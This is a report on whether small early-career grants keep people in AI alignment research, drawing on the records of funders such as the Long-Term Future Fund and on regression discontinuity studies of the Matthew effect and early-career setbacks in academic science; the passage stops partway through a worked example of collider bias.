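# How small early-career grants shape who stays in alignment research

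## What are small alignment grants, and why is their effect hard to see?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and how to notice when they are doing something else. Some of it is experimental. Interpretability researchers, for instance, try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network compute. Other work is closer to pure mathematics, such as agent foundations, which looks for a general theory of systems that pursue goals. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes employ alignment researchers, but newcomers usually need some relevant work to show before they can get hired. That work takes months, and they need money to live on while they do it.

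A small grant is money for one person or a new project, typically under $150,000, that covers months of work rather than years. Philanthropists have spent tens of millions of dollars on these grants since 2017. It is much less clear whether the money changes who stays in the field, what they produce, or which problems they work on. Almost all the causal evidence on those questions comes from academic science, where careers follow a more regular path, so it applies only partly to alignment.

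### What the money buys

Funders rarely publish applications, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more small grants than most, has published invented examples that its managers blended from real ones. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) lists $7,500 for a four-month stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety, $55,000 for a year of independent research into the failures of advanced models by a computer science PhD living somewhere cheap, and $120,000 for a year of interpretability work by someone with a machine learning doctorate. Some examples include no salary, such as $11,000 for human evaluations in a study of fine-tuning and $2,000 to send a student to present a paper at a conference.

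The smallest amount in a later batch, from the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (November 2024), is $6,000 for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code. The largest is $175,000 for three years of a PhD, which is too long and too expensive to count as a small grant, although the same managers judged it against the same standard.

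Real grants look similar. The ARM Fund, a sister fund with the same grantmaking team, lists a nine-month stipend for Marius Hobbhahn, then at a Max Planck research school, and $200,000 of computing for an alignment group at Cambridge. At the smaller end, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers to reimburse people on one of its courses for the cost of running experiments.

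### Where it comes from

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, a mean of a little under $42,700. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600. Close to a third of all its grants were therefore made in a single year, so a study of its grantees is largely a study of people who entered the field around that time.

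In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were closing it. The fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, adding that colleagues might not agree with all of them. One reason was that other funders now run large programmes for the same kind of applicant. The fund had also always relied on part-time managers who spent most of their week on research or on running organisations, and they had found things they would rather do. Parikh did not want to replace them with full-time grantmakers, who in Parikh's view get too little contact with the work to form deep opinions about it.

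The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that carried the legal risk, also found some grants awkward to make, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy advocacy. Parikh was often keenest on these grants, but over time began to take the charity's constraints into account when choosing what to consider. The fund's record therefore partly reflects which grants the charity was comfortable making.

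About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders combine evaluators' rankings using a method called the S-Process. About $0.9 million more helps start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin and will mainly support early-stage work in technical AI safety and AI governance, along with field-building and forecasting. It will consider a few grants on other subjects, such as whether digital minds could be sentient, but nothing on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

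EA Funds also wants more of the new fund's applicants to be founders, arguing that the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and stipends for developing people but too few organisations to employ them. How well the old fund chose its grants is not much of a guide to how well the new one will. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, takes this view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It recommended the old fund in 2023 but will not apply that assessment to the new one.

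The second large source is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended $6,725,013 in career development and transition grants between 2022 and 2024. It listed some earlier scholarships separately, including Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022), worth about $4.8 million over two years. Neither sum went only to alignment. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* offers funding for, among other things, six months of self-guided study for a physicist who wants to do interpretability, a law degree for somebody heading into government, and an unpaid internship in biosecurity. Most funders in this area report totals for "AI safety" or "global catastrophic risk", which overstate what alignment researchers received.

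BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, is a newer funder. Its *Grants* reports 1,359 rapid grants totaling $4.3 million (about $3,200 each) and 84 career transition grants totaling $5.3 million (about $63,000 each), again combining AI and biosecurity. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round in 2026 with awards of $5,000 to $50,000, including career transition grants. Manifund also does regranting, in which chosen individuals give away a budget at their own discretion. These sums look small next to institutional funding. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research and named a first 60 grantees.

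Paid fellowships are related to small grants but provide more than money. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow* advertised nine weeks in London in early 2026 with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. Fellows also got a mentor, computing, meals, workshops, and desks next to people already in the field. If they do well afterwards, the stipend may have had little to do with it. The distinction is less clear for some grants. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* combine money with weekly progress updates, regular advice and introductions.

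### Why a success rate says little about a grant

Retention, the obvious outcome to ask about, means still working in the field at a stated time after the funding decision. Funders can usually name some former grantees who stayed. Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients of its transition grants, all of whom now work on AI safety or a neighbouring problem. One of them, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft, used the grant to take a master's degree, and now tests AI models for the UK government.

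The profiles cannot show what would have happened to the same person without the grant. Souly might have stayed at Microsoft, or saved for a year and then taken the same degree. Funders make claims about this fairly freely. EA Funds, for example, says a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all. That is plausible, but EA Funds offers no data for it.

Comparing people who got grants with applicants who didn't is a misleading way to measure the grants' effect. Suppose 200 people apply to a fund, reviewers rate each of them high, borderline or low, and the fund has money for 100. Two years later, someone counts how many of them still work in alignment.

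| Rating (invented figures) | Funded | Of these, stayed | Unfunded | Of these, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 54 (90%) | 0 | none to compare |
| Borderline | 40 | 26 (65%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Low | 0 | none to compare | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Overall, 80% of the funded applicants stayed and 40% of the unfunded, a gap of 40 points. Among borderline applicants, whom the reviewers rated alike, the figures are 65% and 60%, and the gap is 5 points. If the grant adds about 5 points for the highly rated group as well, then 75 of the 100 funded applicants would have stayed without a cent, and the raw gap splits up like this:

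raw gap (40) = effect of the grant (5) + difference that existed anyway (35)

The 35 points come from the reviewers picking people who were likely to stay and turning down people who were likely to leave. A fund that chose people well would show a high success rate even if its grants were useless. But the table includes no highly rated applicants who went without money, so we can't tell from it whether the grant helped that group more, less or not at all.

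Selection can also make grants look less effective than they are. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot find the money elsewhere, and it says it may turn down promising applicants who already have equivalent support. Those applicants are quite likely to stay in the field, but a comparison would count them as unfunded. Without knowing how a particular funder chooses, one can't tell whether a raw comparison of funded and unfunded applicants overstates or understates the effect of its grants.

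### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The 5-point figure is reliable only if something close to chance decided which borderline applicants got the money. Funders sometimes create these conditions unintentionally. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead evaluator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and reached 2.9 by August 2023, because strong applications had increased while donations had fallen. The fund would have accepted an application averaging 2.8 in June 2023 but rejected it in August.

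A regression discontinuity study uses such a threshold to estimate a grant's effect. The researcher measures how retention rises with the review score, separately below and above the threshold. On both sides, applicants with higher scores will presumably stay more often because of ability, commitment and whatever else the reviewers noticed. But an applicant just below the threshold at 2.85 (a near miss) hardly differs from one just above it at 2.95 (a narrow win), except that the second has a grant. The size of any jump in retention at the threshold therefore estimates the grant's effect.

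A regression discontinuity fails if someone can steer a particular applicant across the threshold. A manager who badly wants to fund a person at 2.8 might find a reason to score them 3.1, or ask a sympathetic colleague for a second opinion. Then only the narrow wins would include people with a champion. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that it scored carefully only near the threshold, since a clear yes or no needed no precision. The scores are therefore best where the comparison takes place, but they are also the scores that managers had the most reason to think about. More reassuringly, some rejections had little to do with the applicant. In November 2023 the fund described a set of promising applications, fictionalised as before, that it had turned down only because it was short of money.

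One could also use the moving threshold by comparing June's applicants with August's. This would be riskier, because the job market and the supply of other grants also change from month to month, and the fund thought its applicants were getting better.

The main limit of a regression discontinuity is that it estimates a grant's effect only for applicants near the funding cutoff, not for those every manager wanted to fund or those who had no chance. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a common type of borderline applicant in 2023: a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a prestigious university who wants to do independent research, with clear interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional to show yet. A first grant might change the careers of people like this, so the limit is less serious for alignment grants than it could be.

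Random assignment removes the worry about steering. If a fund draws lots among eligible applicants, winners and losers will on average be alike in talent, savings, stubbornness and everything else, including traits no reviewer thought to score. The result also applies to everyone in the draw, not just those near a threshold, though it still doesn't cover people the fund kept out. Chance can also make two small groups rather different. A few science funders have run lotteries of this kind.

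### Too few people, and too little known about them

Either design needs sample sizes that alignment funders may not have. A simple randomised comparison needs about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 60% retention at the usual 5% significance level. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in its whole existence, and a regression discontinuity usually needs a larger sample than a lottery because it relies on applicants near the cutoff. If grants raised retention from 60% to 75%, about 150 people in each group would be enough. A large effect on careers might well be detectable in the existing records, but a modest, worthwhile one probably would not be.

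The effect on research quality is probably even harder to see. EA Funds expects most of its new grants to achieve little or nothing, and a rare great success to make up for the rest. If that is right, the average output of a hundred grantees depends mainly on whether they happen to include one of these successes.

Applicants rejected by one fund often soon find money elsewhere. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed most of its live applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and *Lightcone Commons* (2026) reports also importing applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This helps applicants but makes the effect of a grant harder to measure. Suppose a grant raises retention by 10 percentage points, and half of the applicants who narrowly miss out soon get the same money elsewhere. Comparing them with grantees would then show a difference of only 5 points,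 because the comparison measures the effect of one funder's approval rather than the effect of having the money.

Information about outcomes is patchy even for people who received grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what the fund's early grantees had done, but many of them have little presence online. If a search turns up nothing, the person may have produced nothing or may never have posted their work. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, counts 327 grants paid and 52 grantees who asked to be left out of the fund's public write-ups. The reasons behind decisions can be just as hard to find out. Giving What We Can (2023), in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, recommended the fund to donors but also wanted it to record its reasoning more fully and more often. Without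 that record, a later researcher has trouble telling which applicants the managers considered equal.

Surveys fill some of these gaps, but most respondents are people who stayed. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people to learn what had drawn them into work on the long-term future. It mainly invited people that it or its advisers already knew, and most of them were involved in the work or interested in it. Someone who took a grant, disliked the work and went back to an old job was unlikely to be included. MATS, a research fellowship, describes its own alumni survey as heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful.

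Retention is also a crude measure of whether a grant worked. A person who spends four months on alignment, finds they are bad at it and leaves may have used the money well, but they count as a loss. BlueDot asks applicants what its money would change about a transition, and the possible answers it lists include timing, focus, ambition and quality, as well as whether the move happens at all. Bryce Cai, another grantee Coefficient Giving profiles, guessed that the move into AI safety would have come several months later without the grant. If that guess is right, the grant added several months of work, but a count of who was still in the field three years later would show no effect.

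## Does narrowly winning an early grant keep researchers in science?

Sociologists named the advantage of early winners long before anyone could measure it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert K. Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. When a famous scientist and an obscure one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which people who have much receive more and people who have little lose even that.

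Merton wrote about credit, but credit also brings resources, because honoured scientists get better facilities for their next project. He called a related problem "the 41st chair". The French Academy has only 40 seats, so over the centuries it has left out many people at least as good as its members, including Descartes and Proust. Merton attributed some of these exclusions to bad judgement, but most to the fixed number of seats. Similarly, applicants who narrowly miss a grant are often as good as the winners but lose out because the number of grants is limited.

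The laureates' stories could not show that recognition causes later success. Merton cited research in which scientists who won recognition early were more productive afterwards, but they may simply have been better scientists. Later researchers therefore defined the Matthew effect more narrowly, as early success raising the chance of later success, apart from any difference in ability. They could test that claim with regression discontinuity studies.

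### A hard line in the Netherlands

The Dutch research council, NWO, gives recent PhD graduates a €250,000 grant called the Veni. That is well above the $150,000 ceiling for a small grant, but the scheme suits a regression discontinuity unusually well because NWO kept strictly to the evaluation scores, so every winner had scored higher than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

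Among applicants who narrowly won the early grant, 26% later won a Vidi, NWO's mid-career grant worth up to €800,000, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed it. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gap in funding widened with time. Bol and colleagues added up what each applicant had received from four later competitions, two run by NWO and two by the European Research Council. Not counting the original €250,000, the narrow winners were ahead by an average of €40,000 after four years and about €180,000 after eight. By then they had raised more than twice as much as the near misses. More of them had won later awards, though the individual awards were no larger. A difference of a rank or two at the funding line thus led to a gap 40% as large as the one between the best and worst applicants in the scheme, which was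 about €450,000.

The grant also affected academic rank. In 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

Part of the reason is that the near misses competed less. Only 40% of them ever applied for a Vidi, compared with 59% of the narrow wins. A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much this mattered:

chance of winning a later grant = chance of applying × chance of success among those who apply

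Of the near misses, 40% applied for a Vidi and 25% of those applicants won one, so 10% of the group won. Of the narrow wins, 59% applied and 44% of those applicants won, so 26% of the group won. If the narrow wins had applied at their actual rate but succeeded only as often as the near misses, about 15% of them would have won, which accounts for 5 of the 16 points between the groups. If they had kept their 44% success rate but applied only as often as the near misses, their share of winners would have fallen by about 8 points. Applying more often therefore explains between a third and a half of the gap. This split is rough because the people who chose to try again were not a random sample of either group.

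Bol and colleagues also checked whether the near misses had applied less because they had left academia or moved abroad, but neither explained the difference. The near misses had simply chosen not to apply. So the Dutch grant affected how much money people raised and how far they advanced, but there was little sign that it affected who remained a researcher. An alignment applicant who has quit a software job and has no university post might respond to rejection quite differently from a Dutch PhD graduate with colleagues and perhaps a salary.

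### Fourteen programmes instead of one

A result from one scheme in one small country may not hold elsewhere. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how science funders work, obtained the data from six funders: three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. The journal eLife published the study as a preprint with its peer reviews.

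Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won funding later won a grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among those near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about 3 percentage points before rounding. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants apparently came from differences between the applicants rather than from the grant, though this assumes that a grant helps strong applicants about as much as borderline ones.

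Traag and colleagues compared 1,699 people near the funding line and reported "p = 0.087". This is the probability that the narrow winners did no better than the near misses, given the data and a starting assumption that every possible success rate was equally likely. That leaves about a 91% chance that the winners did better. An ordinary p-value would instead be the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the grants had no effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the plausible range for the effect runs from roughly −1 to +7 percentage points, far below the Dutch estimate of 16.

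Results also varied widely between funders. The table uses this report's labels, not the paper's, because Traag and colleagues call rejected applicants near the funding cutoff "near-hit" and funded ones "near-miss".

| Applicants near the funding line | Narrow wins who later won funding | Near misses who later won funding |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (Bol and colleagues) | 26% | 10% |
| Six funders pooled (Traag and colleagues) | 20% | 18% |
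| Luxembourg National Research Fund | 46% | 14% |
| Austrian Science Fund | 19% | 15% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | 38% | 50% |

The last three rows are part of the pooled figure. Only Luxembourg comes close to the Dutch result, and Traag and colleagues suspect this is partly because it encourages grantees to apply again. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the near misses did better, but the sample is so small that this may be noise. Among all Austrian applicants, 23% of those rejected later won funding, compared with 16% of those funded, which is the opposite of the result near the funding line. One of eLife's reviewers pointed out that the paper doesn't explain this.

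Traag and colleagues built a statistical model to use the whole dataset, not just the borderline cases. It assigns each applicant an unobserved "quality", inferred from review scores and citations. Under this model, an applicant of average quality has a 36% chance of applying again within five years of winning, compared with 29% after losing. The difference held under various assumptions and for every funder except a health research agency in British Columbia. Earlier funding did not raise review scores and may have lowered them slightly, although the direction depended on the funder and the assumptions.

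If earlier winners apply more often, they will get more grants even when reviewers treat everyone alike. Suppose reviewers fund 30% of applications from both groups (an invented figure). Out of 100 earlier winners, 36 apply and about 11 get funded, compared with 29 and about 9 for earlier losers. At any success rate shared by both groups, the winners get 24% more grants, because 36 is 24% more than 29. Applied to the near misses' 18%, that would predict about 22% for the narrow wins, slightly more than the 20% that Traag and colleagues observed. They conclude that the Matthew effect comes mainly from who applies, not from reviewers favouring past winners.

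A recent simulation offers weak support for this account. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes three artificial research worlds, each with 500 AI agents that compete for grants over six years. Every agent near the cutoff applied again and none dropped out. Three years later, agents that had narrowly won had received 1.5 units less in later funding than those that had narrowly missed, with a 95% interval from 14.5 less to 11.5 more. Removing the difference in applying seems to have removed the Matthew effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one. The agents also had no living expenses, which can pressure people to leave research when they lose a grant.

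Most of the 14 programmes had no strict cutoff. Wellcome Trust staff made the final choice with budgets and strategic priorities in mind, and one Canadian programme gave some applicants just below the line a second review. Traag and colleagues therefore estimated each programme's cutoff and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Without a strict cutoff, whatever influenced a borderline decision, such as a panel's preference for younger applicants, might also influence the next decision. But the two groups looked nearly identical in age, years since the PhD, earlier publications and earlier citations, so this bias is probably small.

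A bigger gap is that Traag and colleagues followed people only within a single funder. Someone whom the Austrian Science Fund rejected and a German foundation then supported for 20 years would count as never winning a later grant. If rejected applicants are more likely than winners to go elsewhere, the study overstates the Matthew effect. One peer reviewer called the evidence for the effect "very strong and convincing". That seems fair for the finding that earlier winners apply to the same funder more often. But it is too generous for the comparison of applicants near the funding line, and neither result shows that anybody left science.

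The problem would be worse in alignment, where a rejected applicant can try several funders within a few months and many successful researchers take a salaried job and never need another grant. But some funders now pass applications to each other through Lightcone Commons, so an applicant who narrowly missed out may get a second chance without having to apply again. This should shrink any Matthew effect that depends on people giving up.

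### Staying in science, measured more directly

Later funding is a poor measure of whether someone stayed in research. A scientist who moves to a company lab and never applies for a public grant is still doing research, and so is a professor who keeps applying and failing. Few studies that compare applicants just above and just below the funding line measure departures directly.

*Getting off to a flying start?*, by Non and van Honk, studies a grant that pays early-career researchers to work abroad. It was published by CPB, a Dutch economic policy institute. A committee ranked the applicants, and the funder went down the list until the budget ran out, which allows a clean comparison between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The grant had no significant effect on the probability of leaving academia. It also didn't change how much people published, how often others cited them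 or how many co-authors they had. This result can't rule out a small effect, but it agrees with what Bol and colleagues found about exits among Veni applicants.

Baruffaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Money to move*, used a similar design to study Swiss mobility grants. The grants led researchers to work abroad for a few years, often longer than the grant itself lasted, but did not make them more likely to migrate permanently.

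The results for American postdoctoral fellowships look more favourable to early grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a fellowship that cost about $49,000 per award in 2008, close to the size of many alignment grants. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) followed people who applied for it between 1996 and 2008. They counted applicants as retained if they won NIH research funding at least four years after applying. A fellowship raised the chance of winning any such award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major independent grant by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

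Heggeness and colleagues had planned to consider a regression discontinuity, the method Jacob and Lefgren (2007) had already used in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* to study publications by applicants for the same fellowship. But when Heggeness's team interviewed NIH staff and checked the records, they found that about one decision in eight did not follow the ranking. Program officers sometimes passed over a well-scored application for one that better suited their institute's priorities. The team therefore matched fellows with rejected applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds.

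In the sample Heggeness and colleagues analysed, 26.6% of fellows and 16.5% of rejected applicants later won a research award. After matching, they attribute roughly half of that gap of about 10 points to the fellowship. This estimate could still be too high if program officers were good at spotting promising people whose scores understated their potential, because matching on scores wouldn't account for the officers' judgement. Heggeness and colleagues reply that applicants are a fairly uniform group, already vetted by mentors who encouraged them to apply. That makes a large hidden difference less likely, but they can't test for one.

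*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) covers 814 people who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. After weighting winners and losers to match on recorded characteristics, the study found that winners brought in about 0.6 standard deviations more research income per year. It had first excluded 45 rejected applicants who won an early-career award from another funder. This compares having an award with having none more cleanly, but it also removes the losers who recovered best, which probably widens the gap. The study had no data on promotions or on who left research.

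### When the money stops

The clearest evidence that money keeps people in research comes from a study of people who had not applied for grants themselves. Most staff in an American biomedical lab are paid from grants that the head of the lab has won. If a grant expires before it is renewed, the lab may be unable to pay them. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham and colleagues (2024) tracked staff during such gaps and compared them with staff in labs whose funding continued.

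In labs that depended on one major NIH grant, a funding gap made staff 4.9 percentage points less likely to work at a US university in the year the grant expired. About 2.9 points of that drop were people with no job in the United States, some of whom may have moved abroad, and the other 2.0 points were people who went into American industry. A year later, staff were still 4.0 points less likely to work at a US university. By the second year after expiry, the difference had shrunk to 0.6 points, but the margin of error was nearly 5 points, so it is hard to say whether people had come back. The share without an American job was still about 2.5 points higher, though the evidence for this is weaker than in the first two years. In the five years before the grant expired, staff employment had followed much the same path in labs that went on to have a gap and labs that did not.

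Labs with more than one major grant showed no comparable effect, with differences all under 1 point and indistinguishable from zero. Faculty also stayed, and the people who left were trainees, such as postdocs. Tham and colleagues studied only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, so some people left because the money was late, not because reviewers had ultimately rejected the research. Universities sometimes cover such gaps with bridge funding, but it was too small to solve the problem.

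Delays may have become more common since. A former NIH employee counted 2,300 new grants at one point in 2026, half as many as at the same point a year earlier (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

An independent alignment researcher living on a stipend has more in common with a postdoc in a single-grant lab than with a Dutch Veni applicant. The stipend may be their only income, and it lasts only months, so the next funding gap is always close. Someone on a six-month grant who waits two months for a decision on the next one faces much the same choice as those trainees. This is a reason to expect small grants to affect retention in alignment more than the Dutch studies suggest. But the comparison is imperfect, because a biologist who takes an industry job counts as a loss to the university, whereas an alignment researcher who joins an AI company's safety team has stayed in the field. A worker who loses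 an expected salary may also behave differently from an applicant who never gets one.

### Income, recognition or discouragement?

A rejected applicant has less money to live on, lacks an award that might impress the next reviewer, and may conclude that trying again is pointless. Each of these would make narrow winners do better than applicants who narrowly missed, but they call for different remedies.

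The funding gaps make loss of income the easiest explanation to isolate. The trainees who left had not been through a competition of their own, so no reviewer had turned them down. Seeing a lab run out of money might put someone off an academic career, but the simplest explanation is that the trainees needed to be paid. Income is a less likely explanation for the American fellowships. Heggeness and colleagues note that rejected applicants often took a postdoc position on a mentor's grant instead, so many still had a salary. They missed out on the standing of an award won in their own name and the practice of running their own project.

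Studies conflict on whether reviewers favor applicants because they have won before. In the Netherlands, narrow winners who applied for a Vidi grant succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 25% for near misses. The winners' publications and citations had not improved relative to those of the near misses, so Bol and colleagues think the earlier award may have impressed reviewers. They say the grant may also have given winners time to write a better proposal, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. Traag and colleagues studied many more applications and found no rise in review scores after an earlier win. Dutch committees may give more weight to past awards than the others do. Funders could test whether past awards sway reviewers by hiding them, and Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should stop supplying that information.

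Discouragement seems an obvious reason why so many near misses never applied again, especially in the Netherlands, where they had not left academia. One of eLife's reviewers suggested, from anecdote, that some researchers take a single rejection to mean that the whole agency dislikes their work, even though other reviewers would probably read their next application. Bol and colleagues mention lack of resources as well as discouragement. Applying takes time and perhaps some preliminary results, which are harder to get without a grant. Traag and colleagues leave the cause open. Their records cover applications but not careers, so they cannot distinguish people who were discouraged from people who left research.

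Feedback could help show whether near misses stop applying because they are discouraged or because they lack money. Many funders tell applicants only whether they succeeded. Bol and colleagues propose telling near misses how close they came, which costs almost nothing, and Traag suggests the same in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. If a funder told only some near misses, and they applied again more often than the rest, money could not explain the difference. Neither research team has tried this. Drawing lots among borderline applicants might also make rejection less discouraging, since losing a draw is not a judgement on anyone's work.

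Evidence from Canada hints that smaller sums can help too. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it could not fund in full, so that they can strengthen their proposals. Traag and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason they found a weaker Matthew effect there. They did not compare near misses who received a bridge grant with those who did not, so the weaker effect could have other causes. A bridge grant also combines several remedies, because it pays for some of the work, shows that the funder thought well of the application, and gives the recipient a reason to apply again. When near misses receive bridge grants, the funding line no longer separates people with money from people without it, so a small gap in later success may mean that the bridge grants worked or that the full grants added little.

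## Does winning or losing a grant change the quality of later work?

Winning an early grant seems to help people raise money later, mostly because winners keep applying. That is weak evidence that the grant led to better research. The best-known study found that narrow losers who carried on wrote more highly cited papers than narrow winners, a result known as the early-career setback effect. If the effect is real, early grants might keep people in a field while sparing them a setback that would have improved their work. But Traag and colleagues' replication suggests that much of the effect comes from which losers carried on.

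### Narrow losers at the NIH

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 623 near misses with 561 narrow wins among applications to the NIH between 1990 and 2005. The applicants were seeking an R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent research project, and had first applied to the agency no more than three years earlier. Before the funding decision, the two groups looked alike on everything the researchers measured. The winners' grants were worth $1.3 million over five years on average.

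Seven years after the decision, the share of people still active in the NIH system was about 12 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow wins. Wang and colleagues counted people as active if they applied for or received NIH money at some later point. Using a regression discontinuity, they also estimated that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. Here too, people who disappeared from one funder's records may have stayed in science.

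The near misses who stayed active published about as many papers each as the narrow wins over the next ten years, but a larger share of their papers were "hits", meaning that they ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for the narrow wins. Their papers also drew 19% more citations on average in that period, and 12% more in years six to ten. They did this despite receiving an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years. Wang and colleagues looked for other funders who might have made up the difference and found none.

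The near misses' advantage extended to clinical research. They reported clinical trials in 4.8% of their papers, compared with 3.2% for the narrow wins, and later trials cited the near misses' work more often.

The evidence is less certain than some of the published p-values suggest. The p-values for the raw gaps in hits and citations are below 0.001, but the tests treat each paper as a separate observation, and one prolific researcher can contribute dozens of related papers. In the regression discontinuity estimates, which are larger but only just significant, a near miss raises the hit rate by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041) and citations per paper by 9.67 (p = 0.046).

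Wang and colleagues could not identify what the near misses had done differently. They checked whether these researchers had tried more novel work, found better-known collaborators, switched topics or changed institutions. The near misses may have moved somewhat towards fashionable topics, but controlling for this did not shrink the gap. The remaining possible explanations are factors missing from the records, such as effort or determination.

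Another possibility is that the grant made the narrow winners' later work worse. To test this, Wang and colleagues looked at clear winners, who scored well above the line. The clear winners had performed substantially better than the near misses before the decision, but the two groups performed about equally over the next ten years. They take this as a sign that the near misses had improved. I don't think it settles much, because people who score far above the line have often just had an unusually good few years, and their results would tend to decline anyway.

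Even at face value, the finding gives funders no reason to turn people down. Suppose 70 of every 100 narrow wins stay active, compared with 58 near misses. These levels are invented, but the gap is close to the one in the study. Suppose also that each active researcher publishes ten papers in five years and everyone else publishes none. The narrow wins then produce 700 papers, of which 13.3%, or 93, are hits. The near misses produce 580 papers and, at a hit rate of 16.1%, also have 93 hits. Their higher hit rate only just makes up for the papers lost when more of them left. Wang and colleagues also warn against putting obstacles in young scientists' way.

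### Which losers came back?

If rejection removed the weaker researchers, the remaining near misses would look better even if nobody had improved. To address this, Wang and colleagues reported that the near misses and narrow wins who stayed active had looked alike before the funding decision. They also ran a test they called "conservative removal".

Near misses had left at a higher rate than narrow winners, so Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raised the hit rate of those who remained. This deliberately favored the winners and narrowed the gap, but the near misses still did better, so the team concluded that selection could explain only part of their advantage.

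In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues tested the same effect on the 14 programmes they had used to study later funding. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a score of 1 is average, and then averaged the scores of each person's papers. They compared applicants near the funding line who applied again five years later, using the papers published between the two applications. Those who had narrowly missed funding averaged 6.35, and those who had narrowly won it averaged 3.90. Given the data and the starting assumptions, there was about a 2% chance that the narrow winners were actually doing as well or better.

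So the setback effect reappeared, but only among people who had applied again. When Traag and colleagues included everyone near the funding line, even those who never reapplied, the two groups had similar citation scores after the first decision. They also found no setback effect at any funder over ten years, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the near misses ahead throughout the decade.

The result also depended heavily on one funder. At the Austrian Science Fund, the near misses who reapplied had clearly higher scores than the narrow wins. The differences in Luxembourg and at Canada's health research agency were in the same direction but not significant. At the other two Canadian funders, the narrow wins had higher scores, also not significantly, and the Wellcome Trust had no borderline applicants who reapplied. One eLife reviewer thought the Austrian fund alone was driving the effect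 and that the paper should make this clearer. Another asked to see the ten-year analysis, which the preprint mentions but does not show.

### How reapplying can create a false effect

Traag and colleagues suspect collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence, in this case the decision to reapply, which may depend on whether someone won the first grant and on how well their papers are doing. If a study includes only people who reapplied, losing the first grant can be correlated with being highly cited even though neither caused the other.

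Suppose there are 12 near misses and 12 narrow wins, and the grant has no effect on anybody's citations. Each group has four people with a citation score of 9, four with a score of 5 and four with a score of 1. Half the winners reapply, regardless of their scores. Losing is discouraging, so only the losers with a score of 9 reapply.

| Citation score (invented figures) | Near misses | Of these, reapplied | Narrow wins | Of these, reapplied |
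|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
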